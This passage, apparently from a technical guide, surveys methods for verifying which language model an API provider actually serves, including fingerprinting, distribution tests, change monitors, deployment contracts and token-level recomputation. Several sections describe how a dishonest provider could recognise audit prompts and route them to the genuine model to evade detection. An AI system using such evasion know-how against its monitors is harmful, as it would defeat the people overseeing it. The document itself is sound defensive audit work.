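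A version that chose among 42 known models was right 95.3% of the time. Another version, which lets users add models to the database without retraining, was right 91% of the time for models included in its training and 81.2% of the time for models that were not. The hardest model to identify was Llama 3 70B, which the classifier confused with a fine-tuned derivative.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Many models cannot give their own name, and Pasquini and colleagues found several open models that gave theirs as ChatGPT, probably because their developers had trained them on ChatGPT's output. A relay can also put a false name in the system prompt. A wrong answer is still a useful clue if the model gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi.

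LLMmap tolerates different settings, so it is better at checking a model's identity than its integrity. If the provider added a system prompt to the insurer's approved model, LLMmap should still identify the model correctly, whereas Model Equality Testing might flag the change without showing what it was.

### Counting short choices

Language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, each model favours certain numbers, and the favourites differ between models. Miao and colleagues built their distributional fingerprint audit on this habit. Its procedure is simple enough to set out in full:

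1. The auditor writes five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list. Software sorts every reply into one of the listed options or an "invalid" category.
2. The auditor sends each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted endpoint and stores the counts as the reference fingerprint.
3. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times to the suspect endpoint, making 250 requests.
4. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. It adds up (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count over all the options, where the expected counts assume that both endpoints share the same preferences. The total gives a p-value.
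5. The auditor combines the five p-values into one and flags the endpoint if the result is 0.05 or less.

The last step uses the Cauchy combination test, which gives very small p-values far more weight than middling ones:

*T* = average of tan[π(0.5 − *p*)] over the five prompts

combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*) ÷ π

If the five p-values are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001, the first four prompts show nothing unusual. The fifth contributes about 318 to the sum, which makes *T* about 64 and the combined p-value about 0.005, so the auditor would flag the endpoint because of that one prompt. This helps because two models may answer alike when asked for a favourite colour but differently when asked for a favourite number.

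Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, letting each stand in for every other, and ran 1,000 audits of each of the 240 pairs. For most pairs the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001, compared with 0.5 or more when the claimed model answered. Even the hardest pair, Tencent's Hy3 answering as GLM-5.3, had an average of about 0.005. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reusable reference fingerprint cost between $0.06 and $0.96. More than 99.5% of decisions about these four were correct.

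The results are excellent when one model is completely swapped for another and nothing else changes. But the earlier tests with altered configurations showed that a harmless instruction about answer format can also make an unchanged model fail.

Once an endpoint fails, the auditor can compare its counts with the stored fingerprints of other models and choose the best fit. In simulations, this method identified the substitute 98% of the time with five replies per prompt. The method can work only if the real substitute is among the candidates.

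Other recent tests also use short answers. *One Token Is Enough* describes probing 165 models in four languages for less than $35. With about 120 one-token queries, its check reached an equal error rate (the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally common) of 10.6%. The full set of queries reduced this to 7.3%. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's factual knowledge, where even wrong answers can be repeatable. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to a model's choice of tools when it works as an agent, which could suit a customer whose software acts on the model's decisions.

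### When only some requests go to the substitute

Suppose a provider mixes a substitute's answers in with genuine ones. If *s* is the substitute's share of requests and *R* is its distribution of replies, the customer sees:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = (1 − *s*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) + *s* × *R*(*y* | *x*)

As *s* falls, the mixture moves closer to the approved model's own distribution. Imagine a single prompt that asks for a number. The reference picks "7" 60% of the time, and a suspect endpoint that always uses the substitute picks it 45% of the time. With 250 answers from each, the gap measured in standard errors is:

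*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2 ÷ 250) ≈ 3.4

An honest endpoint would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 audits, so the auditor can be fairly confident that something differs. Now suppose that only 10% of requests go to the substitute. The suspect picks "7" 58.5% of the time, the gap shrinks to 1.5 percentage points and *z* is about 0.3. The auditor would flag the endpoint in roughly 6% of audits, barely more often than an honest one. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of answers needed from each endpoint is:

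*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.585 × 0.415) ÷ 0.015² ≈ 17,000

About 170 answers would be enough to detect the complete swap. If the substitute handled only a tenth of requests, the test would need about 100 times as many, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. At the prices Miao and colleagues found, 17,000 short requests would cost only about $0.20 to $3.30. The greater difficulty is that the provider could easily notice so many requests for a random number.

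The test needs far fewer answers if the two models respond to the prompt more differently. If the substitute almost never picked "7", a 10% share would create a gap of 6 percentage points, and about 1,100 answers from each endpoint would be enough to detect it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes running a small pilot to estimate how hard the two models are to tell apart before deciding how many queries to buy.

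Miao and colleagues also estimated what share of the replies came from the substitute model, by finding the mixture of stored fingerprints that best fit the replies. In simulations that resampled stored answers and assumed a constant share, the typical error was below 2 percentage points with 500 replies per prompt, or 2,500 in all. If the method works on live services, the insurer could use it to check how often a relay uses a declared fallback model.

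#### Looking for individual odd replies

Averages are a poor way to find a few unusual replies in a large batch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that looks for those replies individually. To run it, the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which the insurer has because its model is open.

The auditor runs every reply through a trusted copy of the model and calculates how improbable the reply is under that copy, compared with the copy's own typical replies. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to make the whole batch more or less probable. The software therefore finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal, then counts the replies whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above normal. It compares this count with a threshold based on the trusted copy's own replies under 16 to 19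 acceptable configurations.

The test sent 200 requests and collected one reply to each. When a substitute model answered 10% of them, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request style. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. An audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, which the insurer could rent.

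Under the same tolerance for ordinary settings, Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10% substitutions. The test proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each reply among many from a trusted copy of the model, also detected none. The comparison used adapted versions of both tests, but Model Equality Testing also failed in a separate check with its usual ten replies per prompt.

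With ordinary user settings, the test in *API-TAIL* never detected the previous Qwen release answering 10% of requests when its developer's own platform served it, even with 400 requests. When another host served the same release, the test detected it 69% of the time with 200 requests. The insurer should therefore try the test on the substitutes it considers most likely before relying on a pass.

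### Lower-precision copies of the same model

A quantised copy of a model is harder to detect than a different model because it responds in almost the same way as the original. Cai and colleagues tried several output tests for detecting quantised copies in 2025, mainly comparing models with their 8-bit copies.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the two versions' text apart | 49% to 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50% |
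| Ask the model who it is | Replies gave the family and developer; questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Model Equality Testing | Power below 20% for smaller models, even when the 8-bit copy answered everything |
| Compare benchmark scores | On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8% |
| Remove randomness and look for identical text | Over 100 prompts, outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy |

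Model Equality Testing initially did better with larger models, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, partly because their figure also covered 4-bit copies and watermarked models, which are easier to detect.

Some services return the probability of each token, which is more sensitive than the text to small changes in the weights. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities also shifted with the software and the type of chip. Providers can stop supplying them, too. The later conference version of their paper calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", and Cai and colleagues recommend special hardware instead.

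That verdict seems too broad for complete swaps, which the newer tests detect cheaply, but it still looks right for changes in numerical precision. API-TAIL deliberately counts 8-bit weights as acceptable, and each of the 240 pairs in Miao and colleagues' main experiment consisted of two different models. If the insurer approved 16-bit weights and wants to rule out an 8-bit copy, these results give it little reason to trust a pass.

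### Audits of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the first large survey with these methods, which is now mainly of historical interest. They tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, all offering versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1. They compared each endpoint with both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They repeated each test ten times at a 1% significance level and counted a failure when at least half the repeats rejected equality.

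Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, Amazon Bedrock's had several failures, and Azure's and Together's had none. The output of one Perplexity endpoint differed from that of the published Llama weights as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A different sampling setting can also change the text a great deal, so this result does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

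Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", a riskier part of the market. They searched the code of research papers from two 2024 conferences for unofficial endpoints, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. They then audited eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025.

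The fingerprint test that 11 of these endpoints (45.83%) failed was LLMmap, which matched their replies to models other than the ones advertised. Three more endpoints matched the right model unusually poorly. To check the method, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with known substitutes:

| Test | Correct decisions | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
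| LLMmap | 96% | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 88.33% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should fail by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. However, the check covered only three claimed models. A mismatch also does not always suggest an attempt to save money. Two of the 11 endpoints claimed to serve a "mini" model from OpenAI but matched a larger, more expensive one, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply.

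#### Different behaviour and a different model

Zhang and colleagues count a difference in behaviour as evidence of substitution only if the replies also match those of a specific other model, and even then they do not treat the match as proof. Two of their cases support this caution.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% to about 37% at the three shadow services, yet LLMmap correctly identified the model at all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. If so, the insurer would get the model it had approved, but the answers would be too inaccurate to use safely.

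The opposite happened with GPT-5. At two services, fingerprinting matched its replies to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its scores on a difficult mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service's. A model that small should have done far worse. The replies may have come from a model other than GPT-5 or GLM-4-9B, or the fingerprint may have been wrong altogether and GPT-5 was answering.

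*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial relays and also reported silent substitutions. The researchers classified replies, and they also held 25-turn conversations and recorded how many tokens the relay reported reusing from earlier turns. A sudden drop in that number can mean that a different model has taken over and has to process the conversation from the beginning. The count is useful as supporting evidence, but the relay reports it and could falsify it.

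### Limits on what a test can prove

Every test described so far needs a trusted reference. For a closed model, that is usually the maker's own endpoint, so the customer can check a relay but cannot independently check the maker. If the maker changes the model, new reference replies will change too. For an open-weight model, the insurer can run its own copy or pay someone else to run it. The reference should use the full approved configuration, or the test may flag a difference that the insurer introduced. A change that the contract permits can also lead to a false accusation.

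The result applies to a batch of requests, so it cannot settle a dispute over one claim summary. *DiFR* (2025) explains that Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test check whether replies fit the reference's distribution, without trying to reproduce any particular reply. Even API-TAIL's most surprising replies do not prove which model answered those requests, because the approved model sometimes writes odd replies too.

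A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe how it could compare incoming prompts with known test questions, send any matches to the advertised model and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. Hundreds of identical requests to pick a colour would be especially easy to spot. When Pasquini and colleagues let an operator intercept only two kinds of revealing reply, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, although they recovered most of the loss by switching to other queries. The rank-based test's developers had not tried it against a provider that knew how it worked.

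The insurer can make its tests harder to recognize by using real claims, sent from its usual account during normal working hours. API-TAIL suits this well because it needs only one reply to each prompt. Recognition matters much less if the wrong model is answering because of a routing fault or an engineer's unapproved change, since neither is likely to affect test requests differently from others.

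### Marking reasoning summaries

One proposal avoids some of these problems by involving the provider. Many services that run reasoning models hide the model's full reasoning and show the customer a short summary. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a different secret watermark in the summary for each model.

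A trusted auditor assigns each approved model a secret set of tokens, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small adapter that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. The provider uses the adapter without learning the set. Later, the auditor counts how many tokens in a summary belong to the set for the claimed model. A low count suggests that another model wrote the summary. Because the adapter marks every summary, the provider gains nothing by recognising test requests, and the auditor can run the check on a single summary.

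The method detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiments used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. Deleting or reordering words barely affected detection, but rewriting the summaries with the help of another language reduced average detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute model trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the approved model 63% of the time.

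The insurer would also have to persuade its provider to take part. The mark covers only the summary, so a provider that generates the summary and the answer separately could use the approved model for the summary, which would still pass, and a cheaper one for the answer.

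## Detecting change over time and separating authorised from unauthorised changes

A customer without a trusted copy of a model, such as an insurer, can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. On the day it approves the model, the insurer sends a fixed set of requests and stores the answers as a baseline. It then repeats the requests on a schedule and investigates if the new answers are no longer consistent with the baseline. This works even when the maker of a closed model runs the endpoint itself, in which case hypothesis tests and fingerprints have no independent reference.

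A baseline can show that something changed, but not which model is answering. If the provider was already serving a substitute on the day of approval, the baseline describes the substitute, and the endpoint will pass later checks for as long as the provider keeps serving it. The insurer can reduce this risk by also running a fingerprint test that day.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged endpoint about 438 times a year, so a monitor has to use a much stricter threshold or report only changes that persist.

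### Watching inputs on which the model is nearly tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a cheap monitor called B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most probable next token. The method works as follows:

1. The customer collects very short prompts, ideally one token long, and sets the temperature to its minimum.
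2. It sends each prompt three times, asking for one token in reply. If the three replies are not all the same, it keeps the prompt as a border input.
3. Once it has five border inputs, it sends each one 50 times and stores how often each reply appeared.
4. At every later check, it sends each of the five prompts three times, making 15 requests.
5. For each prompt, it measures how far the new shares are from the stored ones, averages the five distances, and flags a change if the average is too high.

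The distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. Suppose the stored replies to one prompt split evenly between "The" and "A". If the new replies are "The", "The" and "A", the distance is about 0.17. If all three are "The", it is 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical replies to this prompt a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The model would give three identical replies to each of the five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

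At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its top token, but its replies can still vary. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding, which can turn a near-tie between tokens into an exact tie, and to small differences in the server's arithmetic between runs.

#### Why a tiny change in the weights shows up

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If only tokens A and B are in contention, *d* is A's lead over B and *T* is the temperature, the probability of A is:

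*P*(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When the two are tied, *d* is zero and A appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model slightly and A's score rises by 0.01 relative to B's. At a temperature of 1, A's probability moves from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

A prompt is useless for detecting small changes if one token is the clear favourite. If token A leads by 5, a shift of 0.01 leaves A as the answer every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if one token leads. The result holds for almost any direction of change in the weights, so the customer does not need to know what kind of change to expect.

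### Tests on small, known changes

The same group had built TinyChange, a benchmark for measuring how small a change a monitor can detect. It takes an open model and produces altered copies in graded steps. Some copies have had extra training on from one to thousands of examples, some have lost a fraction of their weights, and others have random noise added to every weight.

The B3IT test scored an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine models with up to 9 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was still 0.87 for models trained on a single extra example.

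Hourly monitoring at this level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best other text-only method, a zero-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much as other black-box methods rests on this comparison, which covered only one other text-only rival, a set of algebra questions, and did not include the newer tests that count short choices.

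### Tracking log probabilities

An even cheaper method came before B3IT, but it needs the logarithms of token probabilities, which only some services return. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities returned. Because these values vary between identical requests, the method averages each token's log probability over a batch of replies. It then calculates the average gap between the old and new batches and assesses it with a permutation test, the shuffling method that Model Equality Testing uses.

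Log probabilities are sensitive to small model changes because each reply contains between 5 and 20 precise numbers, whereas a text reply shows only which token was chosen. On an earlier version of TinyChange with five models, the log-probability method scored an AUC of 0.915 for $0.14 a year, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing at $146. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when half the weights were removed.

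Every method had a harder time detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Changes found on live endpoints

The group ran both monitors on commercial services:

| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
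| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Period | More than four months | 23 days |
| Frequency | Hourly | Daily |
| Suspected changes | 37, on 29 endpoints | 8, each on a different endpoint |
| Where the method can work | 23% of 710 endpoints reached through OpenRouter | 73% to 78% of 131 cheap endpoints |

In the log-probability study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because their weights are published. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The changes remain unconfirmed, but the threshold was strict. The monitor compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a gap only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent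 average gap. This method could miss a slow rollout, so the insurer should also compare each day's replies with the baseline from approval.

One of the eight changes B3IT detected has a documented explanation. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer that had pinned the older model's name would have received answers from the newer one.

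Neither monitor would reliably catch a fault that affects very few requests. When Anthropic's routing bug was sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a daily check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of including any of them. A single odd reply would probably not have triggered an alarm.

Providers can also block these monitors, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. B3IT cannot work if the provider hides the reasoning a model produces before answering, because the customer never sees the first token. A dishonest provider could easily recognise a stream of one-letter prompts. Changes that do not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies end sooner, can also go unnoticed.

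### Deciding whether a change was permitted

Even a perfect monitor would have flagged Together AI's redirect in the same way as an engineer's secret edit. Both methods also react to new chips and serving software, which neither can distinguish from new weights. The insurer could look for a matching change notice, but a notice is the provider's own account of what changed. It would be better to test whether the service still behaves like something the insurer agreed to.

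Ignoring any change within a set tolerance of the approved behaviour would not reliably separate permitted from forbidden changes in coding agents, which are systems that read, edit and run code for a developer. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that permitted changes in these agents were large and forbidden ones small. The provider of such a service often chooses the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before it acts.

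One study of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, measured how far various changes moved its behaviour from the default, relative to normal variation. Three permitted configurations, which included turning reasoning off, had median separations of 4.6 to 13.5. Three altered versions of the weights had median separations of only 1.7 to 3.1. One was a 4-bit copy, one had lost its tendency to refuse requests, and the third had an edit designed to leave its behaviour unchanged. A tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration detected none of these three, and only 26.3% of all substitutes.

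### Testing against a list of permitted deployments

CertClaim addresses this by making the permitted configurations part of what the provider promises. A provider might claim, for example, to serve Qwen3.5-27B in one of a fixed list of configurations. Lu and colleagues call this list a deployment contract. Each entry specifies the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the numerical precision, and any system prompt or context the provider adds. The service fails only if no single entry explains all the evidence.

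The auditor runs the genuine model in every listed configuration and records its behaviour on several batches of coding tasks. Each batch has three tasks, and the model does each one in two versions. For example, a test in one version fails temporarily, to show how the model recovers. The auditor then gives the suspect service fresh tasks of the same kind and collects two sorts of evidence:

- **Behaviour during the tasks** includes how often the model switches between inspecting, editing and testing, and how many calls it makes.
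- **Separate probes** are short requests outside the coding sessions. For open models, they check how probable each reply is under the approved weights, compared with replies generated by a trusted copy.

For each listed configuration, a permutation test on the behavioural evidence gives one p-value, and each of the *E* kinds of probe gives another. The auditor multiplies the smallest p-value by 1 + *E* to correct for multiple tests. The service fails if the result is 0.05 or less for every configuration.

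Suppose the insurer permits two configurations and uses one kind of probe. A substitute might produce these p-values:

| Permitted configuration | Behaviour | Probe | Smallest × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.004 |

The behaviour looks normal for a model with reasoning on, but the probe looks normal for one with reasoning off. If the auditor matched each kind of evidence to a configuration separately, the service would pass. CertClaim fails it, because an honest service cannot be in both configurations at once. In one experiment, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B ran with permitted settings chosen to disguise it. CertClaim detected it every time, while matching each kind of evidence separately detected it 66.7% of the time.

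The rule also limits false accusations. An honest service runs one of the listed configurations, so it can fail only if the test rejects that configuration too, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding entries to the list cannot increase this rate.

### Why more testing can make false accusations worse

A test against one reference configuration checks whether the service behaves exactly as the model did in that configuration. If the provider has moved to another permitted configuration, the correct result is that it does not, and a larger sample makes that result more certain.

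If the reference picks "7" 60% of the time when asked for a number, and a permitted system prompt lowers this to 55%, a test at the 5% level with 100 answers from each configuration would flag the honest service about 11% of the time. The rate would rise to about 30% with 400 answers from each and about 82% with 1,600. Larger samples, which normally reduce mistakes, make them more common here because the test becomes better at detecting a difference that does not matter.

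Lu and colleagues observed the same effect. When they compared only behaviour during the tasks with a single reference, they falsely accused honest services 23.7% of the time with one batch of tasks and 37.0% with four. When the reference included all permitted configurations, the rate never exceeded 3.9%.

### How well the list works

The main experiments covered eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 37,000 coding sessions. CertClaim's own evidence led to false accusations in 68.6% of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B when the default configuration was the only reference. The rate fell to 1.4% when the reference included all nine permitted configurations. For the other seven models, the range fell from 5.6–86.8% to 0–7.1%.

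CertClaim detected every complete substitution in all but one set of tests. In that set, on the coding model Devstral, it caught 80%, and most of the misses were blends of Devstral with its predecessor. CertClaim was less reliable when the provider mixed substitute answers with genuine ones. When GPT-5.4 Mini handled 30% of the calls to a service sold as GPT-5.6 Sol, CertClaim caught only half the cases, even with four batches. The results for closed models also depend on a commercial gateway that supplied both the reference and the suspect answers, so nobody independently confirmed which models were behind it.

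These experiments also cast doubt on *AgentProv*, an earlier test designed for agents. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. It runs 20 such situations 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools. In its developers' tests, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When they added system prompts to unchanged models, it gave false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing.

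Lu and colleagues rebuilt AgentProv from its description and found that it wrongly flagged between 50.9% and 83.3% of honest services. These rates are higher than those AgentProv's developers reported, partly because Lu and colleagues permitted a wider range of changes, including different reasoning modes and temperatures as well as system prompts. However, their version also flagged 20% of honest services in the default configuration, where the developers had seen no false alarms, so differences in how the two groups ran the test may matter too. A customer considering AgentProv should first try it on a trusted copy of the model in every configuration the customer permits.

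A provider can also try to recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. When the provider did this for half of CertClaim's separate probes, detection of the 4-bit copy fell from 100% to 15%. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier could recognise nearly all of the invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits that used real bug reports from the same projects as the customers' ordinary requests.

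### What the written list has to contain

CertClaim can judge a service only against the configurations on its list, so a careless list can undermine the test. Lu and colleagues based their lists on model cards, the settings offered by each service and common practice, not on signed contracts. They counted official 8-bit copies of Qwen3.5-27B as permitted and its official 4-bit copy as a substitute, but another customer could reasonably classify these copies differently.

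For its claims summariser, the insurer might agree the following list with its provider:

| Configuration | Precision | System prompt | Temperature | When the provider may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16-bit | Claims prompt, version 3 | 0.2 | At any time |
| High demand | 8-bit, from a file with a recorded digest | Claims prompt, version 3 | 0.2 | After notifying the insurer |
| New prompt | 16-bit | Claims prompt, version 4 | 0.2 | From 1 March |

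Each entry has to be exact enough for the auditor to reproduce. A clause allowing "reasonable safety instructions" would be too vague, because the auditor needs the text of the instructions to run the model with them. If the parties agree on a range of temperatures, the auditor can test several points within it.

If the list leaves out a harmless configuration that the provider uses, the test may lead to a false accusation against an honest provider. The low false-accusation rates do not reflect this risk, because Lu and colleagues excluded unlisted harmless changes, such as a temperature of 1.3, from their scores. Adding entries can also make substitution harder to detect, because a substitute may resemble one of the added configurations. Lu and colleagues prove that adding entries can lower, but never raise, the best detection rate any such test could achieve.

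Removing a configuration from the insurer's list does not guarantee that the test will detect its use. In the coding tasks, the 8-bit copies of Qwen3.5-27B behaved much like the default version. If the insurer removed the 8-bit configuration, it might still be unable to tell when the provider used it. In that case, it would need the probes or some other control.

The insurer should also specify in the list whether the provider may mix configurations. CertClaim assumes that an honest service stays in one configuration throughout an audit. A provider that sends 90% of requests to one listed configuration and 10% to another breaks this assumption, so the insurer would have to prohibit the mixture or list it as a separate entry.

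The test does not check the last column of the insurer's table. If an engineer switched the service to the 8-bit copy without notifying the insurer, the change would be unauthorised, but the service would still match an entry and pass. To catch this, the insurer would have to work out which entries fit the evidence and compare them with the notices it had received. This may be inconclusive if two entries produce similar behaviour.

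The auditor has to run 216 coding sessions before the first audit to list nine configurations with the minimum of four batches each, and each new entry adds at least 24. For an open model, the auditor can run the sessions on its own copy. To check a reseller of a closed model, it can run them on the maker's endpoint, but only with settings that the maker lets customers control.

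## Recomputing a response with a trusted copy of the model

An insurer that holds the approved weights can check a single claim summary as well as batches of replies. It runs its own copy of the model with the same prompt, settings and random seed, a number that fixes every random choice during generation. If the approved model generated the summary, the rerun should match it almost everywhere. The insurer needs the whole prompt as the model received it, including the template and any system prompt the provider adds.

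### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. The order may depend on how many requests a server is processing together, and it differs between chips and between software. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, and other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which experts process a given token.

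These differences are tiny, but they can determine which of two nearly tied tokens comes next, and everything after that token may then change. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model that always chose the most probable token, and got 80 different replies.

The insurer can avoid this drift by giving its copy the prompt and the finished summary together instead of having it generate a new reply. The copy then scores every possible next token at each point in the provider's text. A disagreement at one token does not affect the text used to score later tokens.

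This also takes less chip time than generating the summary again. A model generating text has to finish each token before starting the next, and for each token the chip spends much of its time moving data from memory. When the text already exists, the chip can process all of its tokens in parallel, often handling three to five times as many per second.

### Scoring each token with Token-DiFR

*DiFR* introduced a method called Token-DiFR in November 2025. It relies on the way vLLM and most other modern serving programs choose tokens. The model gives each possible token a score, the program adds a random number multiplied by the temperature, and the token with the highest total wins. The seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the seed can recreate them. The check works as follows:

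1. The verifier runs the trusted copy once over the prompt and reply to get the scores at each position.
2. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and adds them to the scores.
3. At each position, it finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the total of the token that the provider returned. The result is the margin, which is zero if the two tokens are the same.
4. It caps very large margins, so that one freak token cannot decide the result, and averages the margins over many tokens.
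5. It flags the provider if the average is higher than honest runs of the approved configuration normally produce.

If *s* is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature, the margin between the trusted copy's choice *v* and the provider's token *c* is:

margin = (*s*(*v*) + *T* × *g*(*v*)) − (*s*(*c*) + *T* × *g*(*c*))

Here is an invented example in which the provider returned "The policy excludes storm damage" at a temperature of 0.2:

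| Provider's token | Its total | Trusted copy's choice | Its total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 15.10 | The | 15.10 | 0 |
| policy | 13.40 | policy | 13.40 | 0 |
| excludes | 12.21 | omits | 12.23 | 0.02 |
| storm | 9.40 | flood | 12.90 | 3.50 |
| damage | 14.05 | damage | 14.05 | 0 |

The third token is a near-tie. The trusted copy scored "excludes" at 12.10 and "omits" at 11.95, and the random numbers 0.55 and 1.40 brought the totals to 12.21 and 12.23. Rounding on a different chip could easily reverse that order, so the disagreement means very little.

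Rounding is unlikely to explain "storm", which trails "flood" by 3.50. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 10,000 of the measured margins exceeded 2. An honest provider that generates millions of tokens will still produce some large margins, so the method averages over many tokens before flagging anyone.

### What Token-DiFR detects

The researchers measured detection by AUC, as Chauvin and colleagues did for their monitors. An AUC of 0.93 would mean that a batch of tokens from an altered model scored higher than one from the unaltered model in 93 of 100 pairs.

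These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested, when the honest runs came from two types of chip:

| Change to the service | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate values for earlier tokens | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
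| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The AUC for 4-bit weights passes 0.999 within 300 output tokens, so a single long claim summary could contain enough evidence. But AUC covers every threshold, including some that would accuse far too many honest providers. When the researchers counted only thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1%, the figure for 300 tokens fell to 0.977.

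Token-DiFR also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, while tests based only on the output often miss them. The insurer could collect that many tokens by pooling a few dozen summaries, but the result would then apply to the batch as a whole and not to any one summary.

Even an altered model usually produces the same tokens as the trusted copy. The 4-bit copies matched it about 92% to 93% of the time, compared with 95% to nearly 100% for honest runs. If a short summary from a 4-bit copy matches at every token, the test cannot detect the copy. In that case the insurer is no worse off, because it received the text that the approved model would have written.

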